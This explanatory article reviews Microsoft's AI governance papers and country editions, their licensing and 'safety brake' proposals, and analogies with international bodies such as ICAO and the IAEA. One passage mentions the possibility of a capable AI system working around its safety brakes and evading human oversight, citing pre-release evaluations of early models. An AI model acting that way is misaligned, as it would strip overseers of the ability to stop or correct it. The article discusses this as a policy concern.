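# Microsoft's international AI governance publications and country blueprints

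## What Microsoft published and for whom

Between May 2023 and September 2024, Microsoft published a series of papers advising governments on how to regulate AI. It wrote the first mainly for the United States, then adapted it for the European Union, India, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and produced a more loosely related paper for South Korea. In May 2024 it also published a book on lessons for AI governance from international institutions, such as the agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy.

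The series began when political interest in AI was growing quickly. OpenAI, which Microsoft backs and supplies with computing power, had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2023 the White House met the leading AI companies and asked them for safety commitments. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license the most powerful models. The week after his testimony, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), in which it offered the White House several commitments and endorsed his licensing proposal.

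### The editions and their dates

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, who runs its legal and corporate affairs, signed the forewords to the US, India and Japan papers and the governance chapters for the EU and the UK. Local executives introduced the Canadian, British and Korean papers. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, signed the book with Smith.

| Date | Publication | Written for | Signed by |
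|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* | United States | Brad Smith |
| 29 June 2023 | *AI in Europe: Meeting the Opportunity across the EU* | European Union | Brad Smith (governance chapter) |
| August 2023 | *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India* | India | Brad Smith |
| October 2023 | Japanese edition, launched as *Advancing AI Governance in Japan* | Japan | Brad Smith |
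| 29 November 2023 | *AI in Canada: Meeting the Opportunity and Governing AI in Canada* | Canada | Chris Barry, president of Microsoft Canada |
| February 2024 | *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK* | United Kingdom | Clare Barclay, chief executive of Microsoft UK; Smith (governance chapter) |
| April 2024, posted 13 May | *New Digital Order: A Blueprint for Mutual Prosperity through AI Governance in Korea* | South Korea | Willy Cho, area vice president of Microsoft Korea |
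| 17 May 2024, revised 23 September 2024 | *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* | Governments acting together | Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton |

Some of these dates come from launch posts and news items, not from the papers themselves. Microsoft announced the Canadian paper in a post, *AI in Canada* (2023), on 29 November. The British launch post has no date, but Microsoft (2024) lists it under February in its UK news archive. The best evidence for the Indian paper's date is a news item of 24 August, OnMSFT's *Microsoft unveils blueprint for responsible AI governance in India* (2023).

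Microsoft reused a good deal of text from one country edition to the next, sometimes without adapting it. In a highlighted quotation in the British edition of *Governing AI*, Microsoft promises to test its systems "even before the AI Act is implemented". The AI Act is an EU law, and the UK had left the EU four years earlier. The same chapter refers to an "upcoming" global summit on AI, which Britain had already hosted in November 2023.

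The Korean paper, Microsoft's *New Digital Order* (2024), is more of a separate work. Microsoft organized it around the principles of Korea's Digital Bill of Rights, a government charter, rather than the American outline that the other editions follow. The National Information Society Agency, a state body, supported its publication.

Microsoft does not seem to have published an Australian edition of its 2023 report. *Empowering responsible AI practices*, a web page that listed the company's policy writing in late 2024, included posts on Europe, India, Japan, Canada and Africa but none on Australia. That omission alone proves little, since the page also left out the UK and Korean papers. The Australian "blueprints" are two much later posts by Jane Livesey, who heads Microsoft in Australia and New Zealand, and neither is a version of the 2023 report. The first, from April 2026, is about investment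 and growth. The second, *A blueprint for Australia's success in the AI era*, responded in July to a speech by the prime minister. It welcomed a single national framework for AI and described Microsoft's spending on datacentres and training.

### The five points

The core of the US report is a list of five recommendations, which Smith carried over to the EU, India, Japan and the UK:

1. Governments should build on safety frameworks that public bodies have already written, beginning in the US with the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, issued in January 2023.
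2. Legislators should require a safety brake, meaning a way to slow or stop the system, wherever a high-risk AI system controls critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid.
3. The law should follow the layers of the technology, with different duties for those who run applications, those who build powerful models and those who operate datacentres.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academic and non-profit researchers should have access to the computing resources they need to study AI.
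5. Governments and companies should form partnerships that use AI against the problems new technology brings, from attacks on democracy to gaps in skills.

The first point could be put into practice most quickly. Microsoft suggested that the president issue an executive order requiring firms that sell "critical decision systems" to the federal government to self-attest that they follow the NIST framework. Microsoft used the term for AI that can affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith suggested a stricter rule for Europe, under which suppliers of high-risk systems to public bodies would prove compliance through outside audits. Neither rule would have required much change from Microsoft, which had already promised to adopt the NIST framework and described its internal standard as closely aligned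 with it.

Safety brakes are the most distinctive idea on the list. Smith introduced them with the story of Elisha Otis, the elevator maker, who in 1854 cut the cable of a raised elevator in front of a crowd in New York. His new brake caught the car, and people who had refused to ride in elevators began to trust them.

For AI the procedure has four steps. First, the government decides which systems need a brake. Microsoft initially suggested systems that act on large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run with at least some autonomy and could do large-scale harm. At a water company, the rule could cover a system controlling the pumps but would not cover a customer-service chatbot. Second, developers build in the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage. Third, operators test the system regularly under government supervision. Fourth, the system may run only in a licensed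 datacentre, whose operator must be able to step in if the brake in the application fails.

Microsoft itself asked whether a sufficiently capable AI system could work around its brakes. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight. That finding covers only two models from early 2023 and gives no reason to think that a brake would hold against a more capable system. Microsoft partly conceded this when it went on to argue that the most advanced models need rules of their own.

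The company was fairly specific about openness. It promised an annual report on how it manages AI, backed a public register of high-risk systems, and wanted labels on AI-generated content in important settings so that people can tell a synthetic video from a real one. The last of the five points is the vaguest. It contains hopes for cooperation modelled on the joint defence of Ukraine against cyberattacks, but no rule that a legislature could pass.

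### Layers, compute and licences

Most of the controversy concerns the third point, which involves the stack of technologies behind an AI service. At the bottom are datacentres full of specialised chips. In the middle are general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which developers train on those chips using enormous quantities of text and other data. At the top are the applications through which people use the models, such as a chatbot or a bank's tool for assessing loans.

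Microsoft saw little need for new law at the top layer. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, and using software to make the decision gives it no new defence. The company thought regulators at this level lacked staff who understand AI. For the two lower layers, it wanted new legislation and preferably a new agency.

The new rules would cover only what Microsoft calls highly capable models, a small number of very advanced general-purpose models at or near the frontier of the field. Drawing that line is hard. One way is to measure compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of them a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

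training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would thus need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Training compute appeals to regulators because they can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time. Microsoft acknowledged this in 2023 and proposed that governments begin with a compute threshold, then replace it "in short order" with one based on dangerous or novel capabilities, while admitting that nobody yet knew how to define such a threshold.

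Microsoft wanted developers to need a government licence before building or releasing a model above the threshold, much as a bank needs a licence before it takes deposits. Datacentres that host such models would also need licences. Licensing is a far stronger control than a duty to publish information or follow a standard, because the state can withhold permission in advance.

Unlike a licensing authority, an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, generally has no power to forbid a model's release, even if it finds the model dangerous. None existed when the US report came out. Britain set one up in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By the time of the UK edition, Microsoft was promising to collaborate with it.

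### From one country's laws to rules between countries

The country editions cover what a single state should legislate. In several of them, Smith also raised a problem that national laws leave open. Developers can copy a trained model across a border in moments, and a company that sells in fifty countries may face fifty sets of tests. In *India's AI Opportunity*, he therefore called for a multilateral framework under which a system certified as safe in one country can also qualify in another. This aim is usually called regulatory interoperability, which means national rules are similar enough that meeting one country's helps to meet another's.

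Smith's precedent was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation safety standards. He wrote that these standards mean an aircraft need not be "refitted midflight from Delhi to New York". The European chapter uses the same example with Brussels as the departure city, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Japan* uses Tokyo.

The book examines that one-sentence comparison at length. *Global governance* (Smith and Crampton, 2024) combines chapters by outside specialists on several institutions, including ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's climate science panel, with Smith and Crampton's own conclusions. They describe AI governance as three connected layers: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. The book is about the international layer, while the country editions mostly concern domestic regulation.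 Smith and Crampton propose combining functions from several institutions, such as setting standards and building scientific consensus, rather than copying any one institution.

The revised edition of September 2024 followed more than a dozen discussions with experts from around the world. Participants had called for policy to have a firmer scientific basis, because in some areas it had gone beyond what researchers knew. Many also saw a role for a network of AI safety institutes alongside older bodies. In the revision, Smith and Crampton also gave the United Nations a larger role in building shared scientific understanding. Crampton sat in a personal capacity on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

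### Why a company would write rules for itself

Smith gave his reasons in nearly the same words in most editions. He wrote that technologists had celebrated social media during the Arab Spring and within five years saw it turned against democracy, so this time governments should think about the dangers early. He also argued that AI safeguards "should not be left to technology companies alone". The US report adds a more practical argument, that frontier AI firms know things about their models that regulators do not, and governments will need that knowledge to decide which models to regulate.

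These arguments are reasonable, but a company in Microsoft's position would also have others. Microsoft is a compute provider, renting out computing power through its cloud business, Azure, for others to train and run models. It also builds its own models, and in 2020 it published one with 17 billion parameters that it described as the largest to date. It is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, with a stake of about 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

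Microsoft already had close ties to OpenAI when the first report appeared. The report devoted a page to a datacentre complex west of Des Moines, Iowa, where Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 there. A licensing law like the one Microsoft proposed would have applied to both GPT-4 and the datacentre.

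Microsoft's investment figures have grown since. In the UK edition, Microsoft announced £2.5 billion of spending on British datacentres over three years, a few pages before Smith's advice to legislators. Microsoft (2025) put its Canadian investment at C$19 billion between 2023 and 2027. In Australia, Livesey reported a commitment of A$25 billion by the end of 2029. Governments are Microsoft's customers as well as its regulators. In a later British paper, Microsoft addressed seven recommendations to the country's next government, citing its experience as "a partner to UK public service providers".

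Microsoft therefore has an interest in rules that make AI trustworthy enough for customers to buy and that are similar enough across borders for the company to sell it everywhere. Smith's story about Otis illustrates this commercial interest, since the brake helped sell elevators. That interest does not by itself make the advice bad. Otis's brake worked, and some of Microsoft's proposals would have put real burdens on the company.

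The most awkward of those burdens falls on Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft wanted compute providers to apply a version of "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity, and suggested they might report very large uses of compute to a regulator. Some of the customers it would be monitoring are rival AI developers. In the Korean paper, Microsoft listed a promise not to use non-public information from developers' work on Azure to compete with them.

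## Whether countries should license powerful AI models

Customer checks are one part of a larger permit system, which Microsoft described most fully in the Indian and Japanese editions. Its main argument for permits was that nobody can fully predict what a highly capable model will do. It wrote that larger models had shown abilities that developers had not foreseen and could not observe in smaller ones. Even after rigorous testing, the company had "sometimes only learned about the outer bounds" of a model's abilities once users tried it in a controlled release. Microsoft added that some developers would be malicious or careless.

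This is a good argument for checking models before release, but it also exposes a weakness in licensing. If a developer's tests miss an ability, a regulator relying on those tests will probably miss it too. Microsoft's answer was to keep monitoring models after release.

### What a developer and a hospital would have to do

Suppose a company in Bengaluru wants to train a model above the threshold. Microsoft gave no worked example, but its rules for India would apply roughly as follows.

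Before training, the company would notify the regulator of the planned run and find a licensed datacentre. Microsoft called this step "know your cloud". The company could rent from any licensed compute provider, or build its own datacentre and apply for a licence. To get a licence, the operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft compared this to how states license telephone networks.

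The company would then have its own staff and outside experts test the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities, and the model would have to pass several checkpoints. Microsoft did not say who would decide at each checkpoint, how long a decision could take or whether the developer could appeal. A regulator that can hold an application for a year, rather than a month, can decide which developer wins a market.

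At release, the licence would allow certain uses of the model in a licensed datacentre. How widely the company could offer the model would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users and regulators could manage it. The company would have to keep checking that safeguards worked and that people stayed in control.

The datacentre's operator would have continuing duties to protect the model from theft and attack, exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and help enforce export controls. For sensitive uses, it would also have to identify who is using the model ("know your customer"). Microsoft left open which company should collect and keep that information.

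The text says Microsoft wanted licences for datacentres used for "testing or deployment" of these models, but the accompanying chart also includes training. The chart makes more sense, because Microsoft wanted datacentre operators to help regulators confirm that developers had licences both to build and to deploy models.

A hospital that buys an ordinary AI tool, such as one that drafts discharge letters, would not need an AI licence. It would still be responsible under existing laws on medical care and patient data, so it would need staff who understand the tool well enough to judge its legal risks. It would also have to test the tool in its own setting, because many harms only become visible there.

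If the hospital's tool ran on a highly capable model, the model's developer and the datacentre would hold the licences, though the datacentre might have to identify the hospital as a customer if the use was sensitive. Microsoft called the labelling rule "know your content", the last part of KY3C. It had mainly video and audio in mind, so a discharge letter might not need a label.

The hospital's position would change if it ran a system that controlled critical infrastructure. Microsoft's examples include emergency response, so software that dispatches a city's ambulances could need a safety brake and a licensed datacentre. Its operator would also be held to the standard that it should be "provable" that humans can stay in control at all times. Engineers can prove this for a simple mechanical brake, but nobody has a general method for proving it for a large neural network, whose inner workings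 even its developers only partly understand.

### How the request changed from country to country

The Indian and Japanese editions contain the full proposal, in almost the same words. In the others, Microsoft made the request less directly.

| Edition | Licence for highly capable models | Customer checks | Main local reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Requested, with a new regulator | A duty of datacentre operators in sensitive uses | G20 presidency; planned Digital India Act |
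| Japan | Requested, with a new regulator | A duty of datacentre operators in sensitive uses | G7 presidency; economic security law |
| EU | Requested through a voluntary G7 code | Help for customers who adopt them | AI Act |
| Canada | Shown in a chart and requested through the G7 code | Help for customers who adopt them | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
| UK | Shown in a chart and requested through the G7 code | Help for customers who adopt them | Existing sector regulators |
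| Korea | Listed as a possible measure | Listed among Microsoft's own commitments | Digital Bill of Rights |

Much of the local material in the Indian and Japanese editions is diplomatic. In 2023, India held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies and Japan held that of the smaller G7. Microsoft told both that many countries would look to their "leadership and example on AI regulation". Each edition also used the other country as an example. The Indian edition cited a white paper by Japan's ruling party on the need for "agile" regulation, and the Japanese edition cited the Digital India Act, a planned law that Microsoft expected to put the strictest rules on the riskiest AI systems.

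Some of the Japanese additions have more legal substance. Microsoft noted that a 2022 economic security law covers fourteen critical infrastructure sectors and that its screening system might apply to AI tools essential to their operations. Japan therefore already had some of the legal mechanisms that a rule on safety brakes would need. Microsoft also praised a 2018 change to copyright law that allows developers to use protected works for machine learning. These additions did not change the licensing proposal, which Microsoft carried over from the US report.

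For Europe, Smith asked for "new regulations" on highly capable models and for obligations on the datacentres behind them, but he did not say in that passage that the EU should require a licence. Later in the chapter, he proposed licensing as part of a voluntary code for the G7 countries. States that signed the code would then incorporate licensing into their national systems, so the voluntary code would lead to compulsory permits.

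The customer checks also became weaker. In India and Japan, Microsoft proposed them as a legal duty for datacentre operators. In Europe, Smith noted that the AI Act did not expressly require them and offered to help Microsoft's customers adopt them through a company programme. Microsoft made nearly the same observation about Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before parliament. For Canada, Microsoft also changed several verbs on safety brakes. In the European text, the government "would" define the systems that need a brake and new laws "would" require one, while the Canadian text used "could" in both places.

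The G7 issued its guiding principles and its Hiroshima Code of Conduct in October 2023, so Microsoft's request for a G7 code was out of date by the time the Canadian and British editions came out. Microsoft later listed the eleven principles in its Korean paper, and none of them calls for licensing. Yet the Canadian edition, published a month after the G7 acted, and the British edition both said licensing should be a key element of the code, without mentioning that the G7 had left it out.

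The British edition otherwise fits the British government's approach. Microsoft welcomed Britain's plan to let existing regulators, such as those for medicine or finance, apply existing law to AI in their own fields, but added that the most capable models and their datacentres needed attention too. The European and Canadian texts may be softer because legislators there already had bills in hand, and a company has more influence by suggesting changes than by proposing a rival scheme. Britain had no such bill, so this explanation does not apply there.

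Microsoft's *A Blueprint for Mutual Prosperity through AI Governance in Korea* includes a table matching some provisions of the non-binding Digital Bill of Rights with possible policies. These include a "licensing scheme for highly advanced models", impact assessments and sector-specific guidelines. The foreword's five suggestions for governing the most advanced AI include shared safety standards and more investment in testing, but not licensing. An appendix summarises the 2023 report and repeats Microsoft's commitment to support licensing.

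Microsoft also wrote approvingly of Korea's preference for letting products onto the market first and regulating them afterwards, a principle written into the country's draft AI law, whereas a licence requires approval before release. The paper is therefore best read as a record of Microsoft's continued support for licensing rather than a request that Korea adopt it. Microsoft instead suggested that the draft law distinguish developers of AI systems from the businesses that deploy them, because the draft treated both as business operators. This keeps the idea of different duties for different layers without requiring permits.

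### The case against licences

Critics responded within days of the original US report. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control* (2023) that the plan was too broad because requiring permits for both models and datacentres would give the state control over advanced computing in general.

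Other critics criticized licensing in general. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models "will likely be ineffective or counterproductive". He feared that these measures would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build models. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model and a ban on unlicensed training becomes harder to enforce. They also thought that a market with few models would be fragile, because a flaw in one would affect every product built on it.

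Microsoft responded to the charge of protecting incumbents by saying that the licence would cover only a small number of models. In its paper for India, it wrote that the aim was "not to regulate the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". Developers could choose among several licensed clouds or run their own. In the Korean paper, Microsoft also promised to let Azure customers move their data to another provider.

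The reply is fairly strong for start-ups that build applications, which would need no licence. It is also reasonable for frontier companies, whose tests and paperwork would cost little compared with training. It is weaker for the companies in between, which have fewer lawyers than Microsoft to handle licensing and may be unable to afford a licensed datacentre of their own. More of these companies will cross the threshold each year if it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper.

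Open-weight models are harder to license. Their developers publish the parameters, or weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on any suitable machine. The developer cannot then monitor those users or withdraw the model. Microsoft's licence would allow a highly capable model to operate in a licensed datacentre under continuing supervision. Read literally, the proposal would therefore prevent the open release of any model above the threshold.

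Microsoft did not spell out this consequence. It called smaller open-source models "important" and noted that many experts consider keeping weights secret essential to security. These remarks support allowing small open models and give a reason for keeping the strongest ones closed. The dispute depends on how dangerous the strongest models are. Publishing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be reckless, but if the model is mainly better at writing software, a ban would deprive researchers and smaller countries of a tool they could study and control themselves. They would then depend on a few American cloud providers.

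Microsoft admitted that a threshold based on capabilities did not yet exist, which gives some support to the complaint that licences come too early. Its plan to replace the compute threshold quickly also looks optimistic, because legislatures revise laws slowly and companies that have paid for a licence may come to favour the barrier it creates for competitors.

### What governments did instead

India came closest to a permit system, for two weeks in March 2024. On 1 March, its technology ministry advised online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". A minister said start-ups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that relied on labels and warnings. The episode is an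 imperfect test of Microsoft's idea because the advisory had no compute threshold and no process for granting permission, but it showed how quickly a vague permit rule can alarm small developers. In its November 2025 guidelines, the Indian government said it saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage.

Other governments also chose something other than a licence:

- Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use. It relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation and contains no fines.
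- South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It puts safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute and requires labels on generated content, but developers do not need a permit to release a model.
- Britain's government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to do so.
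- Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when the prime minister had parliament prorogued.
- Australia consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing law and a new AI safety institute.

The EU went furthest. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The model in the earlier calculation, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, would fall just below the threshold. Developers of models above it must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025 and also cover open-weight models.

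Much of this resembles Microsoft's list of licence conditions, including the compute threshold, early notice, testing and security. But a developer tells the Commission about its model without waiting for approval, and the Commission can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The resemblance does not show that Microsoft shaped the law, because many companies, researchers and governments were proposing similar measures in 2023. Microsoft had itself taken the idea of licensing from Altman and the customer checks from banking.

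Customer checks also made little progress toward becoming national law. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could aid cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

Microsoft's support for licensing became less prominent. In its Korean paper of April 2024, the company still listed that support as a commitment. In May 2025 Altman, whose call for licences Microsoft had endorsed two years earlier, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Smith testified at the same hearing, where his prepared remarks focused on electricity, skills and exports. This was a marked change of emphasis from 2023, when he had wanted a new agency to decide which models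 could be built, but not a retraction.

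## Whether aviation, nuclear and financial bodies are good models for AI

A national licence binds only developers within that country's jurisdiction, and by 2023 many people were looking for an international body to cover the rest. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would be modelled on the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and could examine the most powerful systems, require audits and limit deployment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, and others suggested copying the aviation body ICAO or the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments. Klein and Patrick (2024) write in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a Washington think tank, that the search for a single institution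 faded within a year.

Microsoft's book came out of this debate. In October 2023 Smith and Crampton invited experts to a one-day workshop at the company's headquarters in Redmond. Some had studied the institutions under discussion and others had worked in them, including a former head of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The guests then wrote the chapters on individual institutions, and the opening chapter gives Microsoft's own conclusions.

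### Functions before institutions

The workshop led Smith and Crampton to ask which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution to copy. They describe three layers of governance: industry standards, national law and agreements between states. For example, engineers could agree on a standard test for whether a model helps people make a pathogen. A national law could then require developers to run the test, and an agreement between states could let one country accept results from another.

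At the international layer Smith and Crampton wanted three outcomes. States should manage the gravest risks together, such as AI that speeds up the development of chemical or biological weapons. Their rules should be interoperable. And people everywhere should have access to AI and a part in developing it, which the book calls "inclusive progress". Four functions serve these outcomes:

| Function | Institutions that illustrate it | Outcomes it mainly serves |
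|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and managing global risks | IAEA, FSB | Managing the gravest risks |
| Setting standards and getting states to apply them | ICAO, IAEA, FATF, FSB, Basel Committee on bank supervision | Interoperability; managing the gravest risks |
| Building scientific consensus | IPCC | All three |
| Widening access to resources | CERN, IAEA | Inclusive progress; interoperability |

A supporter of a single agency could fairly point out that the IAEA appears in three of the four rows. Smith and Crampton accepted that one organisation can take on more functions over the decades, as the IAEA did. But they thought the more recent pattern was for several bodies to share the work, as in finance, and they expected AI governance to involve many institutions too.

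### Aviation: standards without a police force

ICAO has 193 member states and tries to keep the engineering separate from the politics. Its 36-member Council refers a safety problem to a commission of 19 specialists, which can call on 17 technical panels. A panel studies the problem and drafts a standard. Once the commission has settled the text, two thirds of the Council must vote to adopt it. The standard takes effect four months after adoption unless a majority of member states object within three months. Each state then writes it into national law. ICAO used this process to produce its standards for flight recorders and collision-warning systems.

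The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot enforce its standards. It audits governments and publishes what it finds, but any penalty comes from other governments. Aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz give the example of Mexico in their chapter. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards and downgraded its safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. The regulator also offered Mexico technical help and restored the rating in September 2023.

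The United States had this leverage because it is the world's largest air market. Such leverage would be harder to use for AI. An aircraft has to land where officials can check it, whereas a model can serve customers from a datacentre abroad, or run on a laptop if its developer has published the weights. The United States is also home to most of the leading AI developers, so the country best placed to punish others would often be judging its own companies.

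ICAO is less effective when states want different things. Aircraft cause about 2.5 percent of global carbon emissions, and the EU, impatient with ICAO's progress on reducing them, drew up a trading scheme that would also cover foreign airlines. ICAO then negotiated a compromise, but China and Russia declined to join its voluntary phase, which runs through 2026. Heffernan and Schwartz warned that if the compromise fails, ICAO could lose authority on safety too. Governments all want to prevent crashes, but they disagree about who should pay for cleaner planes. AI raises both kinds of question. States might agree fairly easily on how to test whether AI systems help with biological weapons, but hardly at all on what a chatbot may say about a government.

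### Nuclear power: inspection as part of a bargain

The IAEA became the kind of inspectorate that OpenAI's founders had in mind after its original plan failed. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, its planners expected it to collect nuclear material from advanced countries and distribute it for peaceful use. That scheme never worked, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union began supplying other countries directly. The agency, which opened in 1957, turned to checking that nobody diverted civilian material to weapons. Those checks became compulsory for most states only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

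A state first declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where. The IAEA's roughly 200 inspectors then check the declaration by visiting sites, taking samples and leaving seals on material between visits. Cameras and satellite images cover some of what they cannot see in person. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the chapter, calls this the most radical intrusion on national sovereignty yet devised.

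States accepted international nuclear oversight in return for help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. An AI agency would need a similar offer, perhaps access to advanced chips or models. Governments controlled nearly all nuclear technology in the 1950s and could promise to share it. Today companies own the best AI models, so a government would have to buy access or compel the companies to provide it.

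Findlay acknowledges that the system is unfair. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection but lets the five official nuclear powers choose whether to. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, yet they can sit on the IAEA's board and judge countries that did. Findlay advises against dividing states into permanent "haves" and "have nots" over AI. Avoiding this will be difficult because only a few countries have companies that can train the most capable models.

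Enforcement has been slow as well. In 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council for refusing a special inspection, and the Council merely called on it to comply. North Korea left the agency the next year. The first UN sanctions over its nuclear programme came in October 2006, days after it had tested a bomb. (The book misdates them to 1996, which makes a thirteen-year delay look like three.)

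The IAEA has no compulsory safety inspections for nuclear power plants. States did not accept them even after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The agency relies on voluntary reports, visiting experts and recommended standards. Findlay writes that these standards tend to sink to the lowest common denominator but have still improved how states behave. This voluntary part of the IAEA's work is probably the likelier precedent for AI, since states have been far more willing to accept codes of conduct than inspectors.

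Findlay makes the usual objection to the nuclear analogy, which is that the technologies differ. Someone who wants a bomb must mine uranium, enrich it, shape it into a weapon and find a way to deliver it, and inspectors can look for each step. A trained model, however, is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost, and private companies rather than governments build most models. Findlay concludes that AI may be harder to govern than nuclear technology.

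The objection is decisive for models whose weights are already public. It is weaker for training a new frontier model, which takes many specialised chips in datacentres that use a great deal of electricity. Smith and Crampton's scheme for notifying governments of training runs and licensing compute providers depends on those physical requirements. They wanted developers to answer to their home governments rather than to international inspectors, partly because many countries would fear that foreign inspection could leak sensitive information.

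### Finance: pressure without a treaty

The financial bodies are not based on a treaty. The G7 set up FATF in 1989 to coordinate action against money laundering, and it now has 39 members. Officials from member countries assess one another's laws, visit to see whether those laws work, and publish the results. FATF also keeps public lists of countries that fall short. The lists carry no formal penalty, but foreign banks respond by charging customers from those countries more and delaying their payments. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on the lists, considers this pressure extremely effective. FATF's recommendations have reached about 200 economies.

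In finance, the pressure depends on thousands of banks that have their own reasons to avoid risky customers. AI has no equivalent yet. Insurers or large corporate buyers might one day refuse models from countries with poor oversight, but a criminal group looking for a model without safeguards would ignore their refusal.

The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to look for dangers building up across the financial system and to coordinate a response. Smith and Crampton valued it as an example of early warning, but Christina Parajon Skinner, who wrote the finance chapter, said it was difficult to tell what effect its warnings have.

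Skinner worries more about accountability. National legislatures did not create these bodies, but the bodies' standards often end up in national law. Outsiders cannot easily find out who sits in the working groups or whose interests they represent, so special interests can capture the process. This warning applies to Microsoft's advice. Smith and Crampton wanted AI safety institutes to work closely with academics, civil society and industry on safeguards for the most capable models, and the companies that the safeguards would bind have much of the expertise in that field.

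Findlay had the opposite complaint about the IAEA. He thought the agency had suffered from keeping the nuclear industry at a distance for decades. He pointed to the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions have formal seats alongside governments. That arrangement would also meet part of Skinner's objection, because the public can at least see who is taking part.

### Shared science and shared machines

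The IPCC has the narrowest job of the institutions in the book. Its authors, mostly unpaid volunteers, review published research every five to seven years. For the latest report on climate impacts, they cited 34,000 articles and answered 62,000 review comments. Governments then approve the summary sentence by sentence, which makes it hard to disown the findings later but also lets them weaken the text.

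Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, who have both been IPCC lead authors, doubted that this method would transfer directly to AI. Climate scientists work from an open, peer-reviewed literature, while companies and defence ministries may hold much of the important knowledge about AI. The IPCC also works alongside a UN climate treaty whose members ask it questions and use the answers. Even so, annual greenhouse gas emissions rose from about 38 billion tonnes in 1988, when the UN founded the panel, to almost 55 billion in 2022. Speed is another difficulty, since one IPCC cycle takes longer than ChatGPT has existed.

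In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research each year. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, and the United States voted against. Microsoft had said it supported a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and benefits when the UN's advisory body on AI delivered its final report in September 2024.

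The panel covers the assessment part of the IPCC's role, on a timetable better suited to AI. Governments do not approve its conclusions line by line, which gives them less chance to soften the conclusions but also less reason to feel bound by them. The panel informs a UN dialogue on AI governance rather than a treaty, and it cannot make companies hand over evidence. Its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit.

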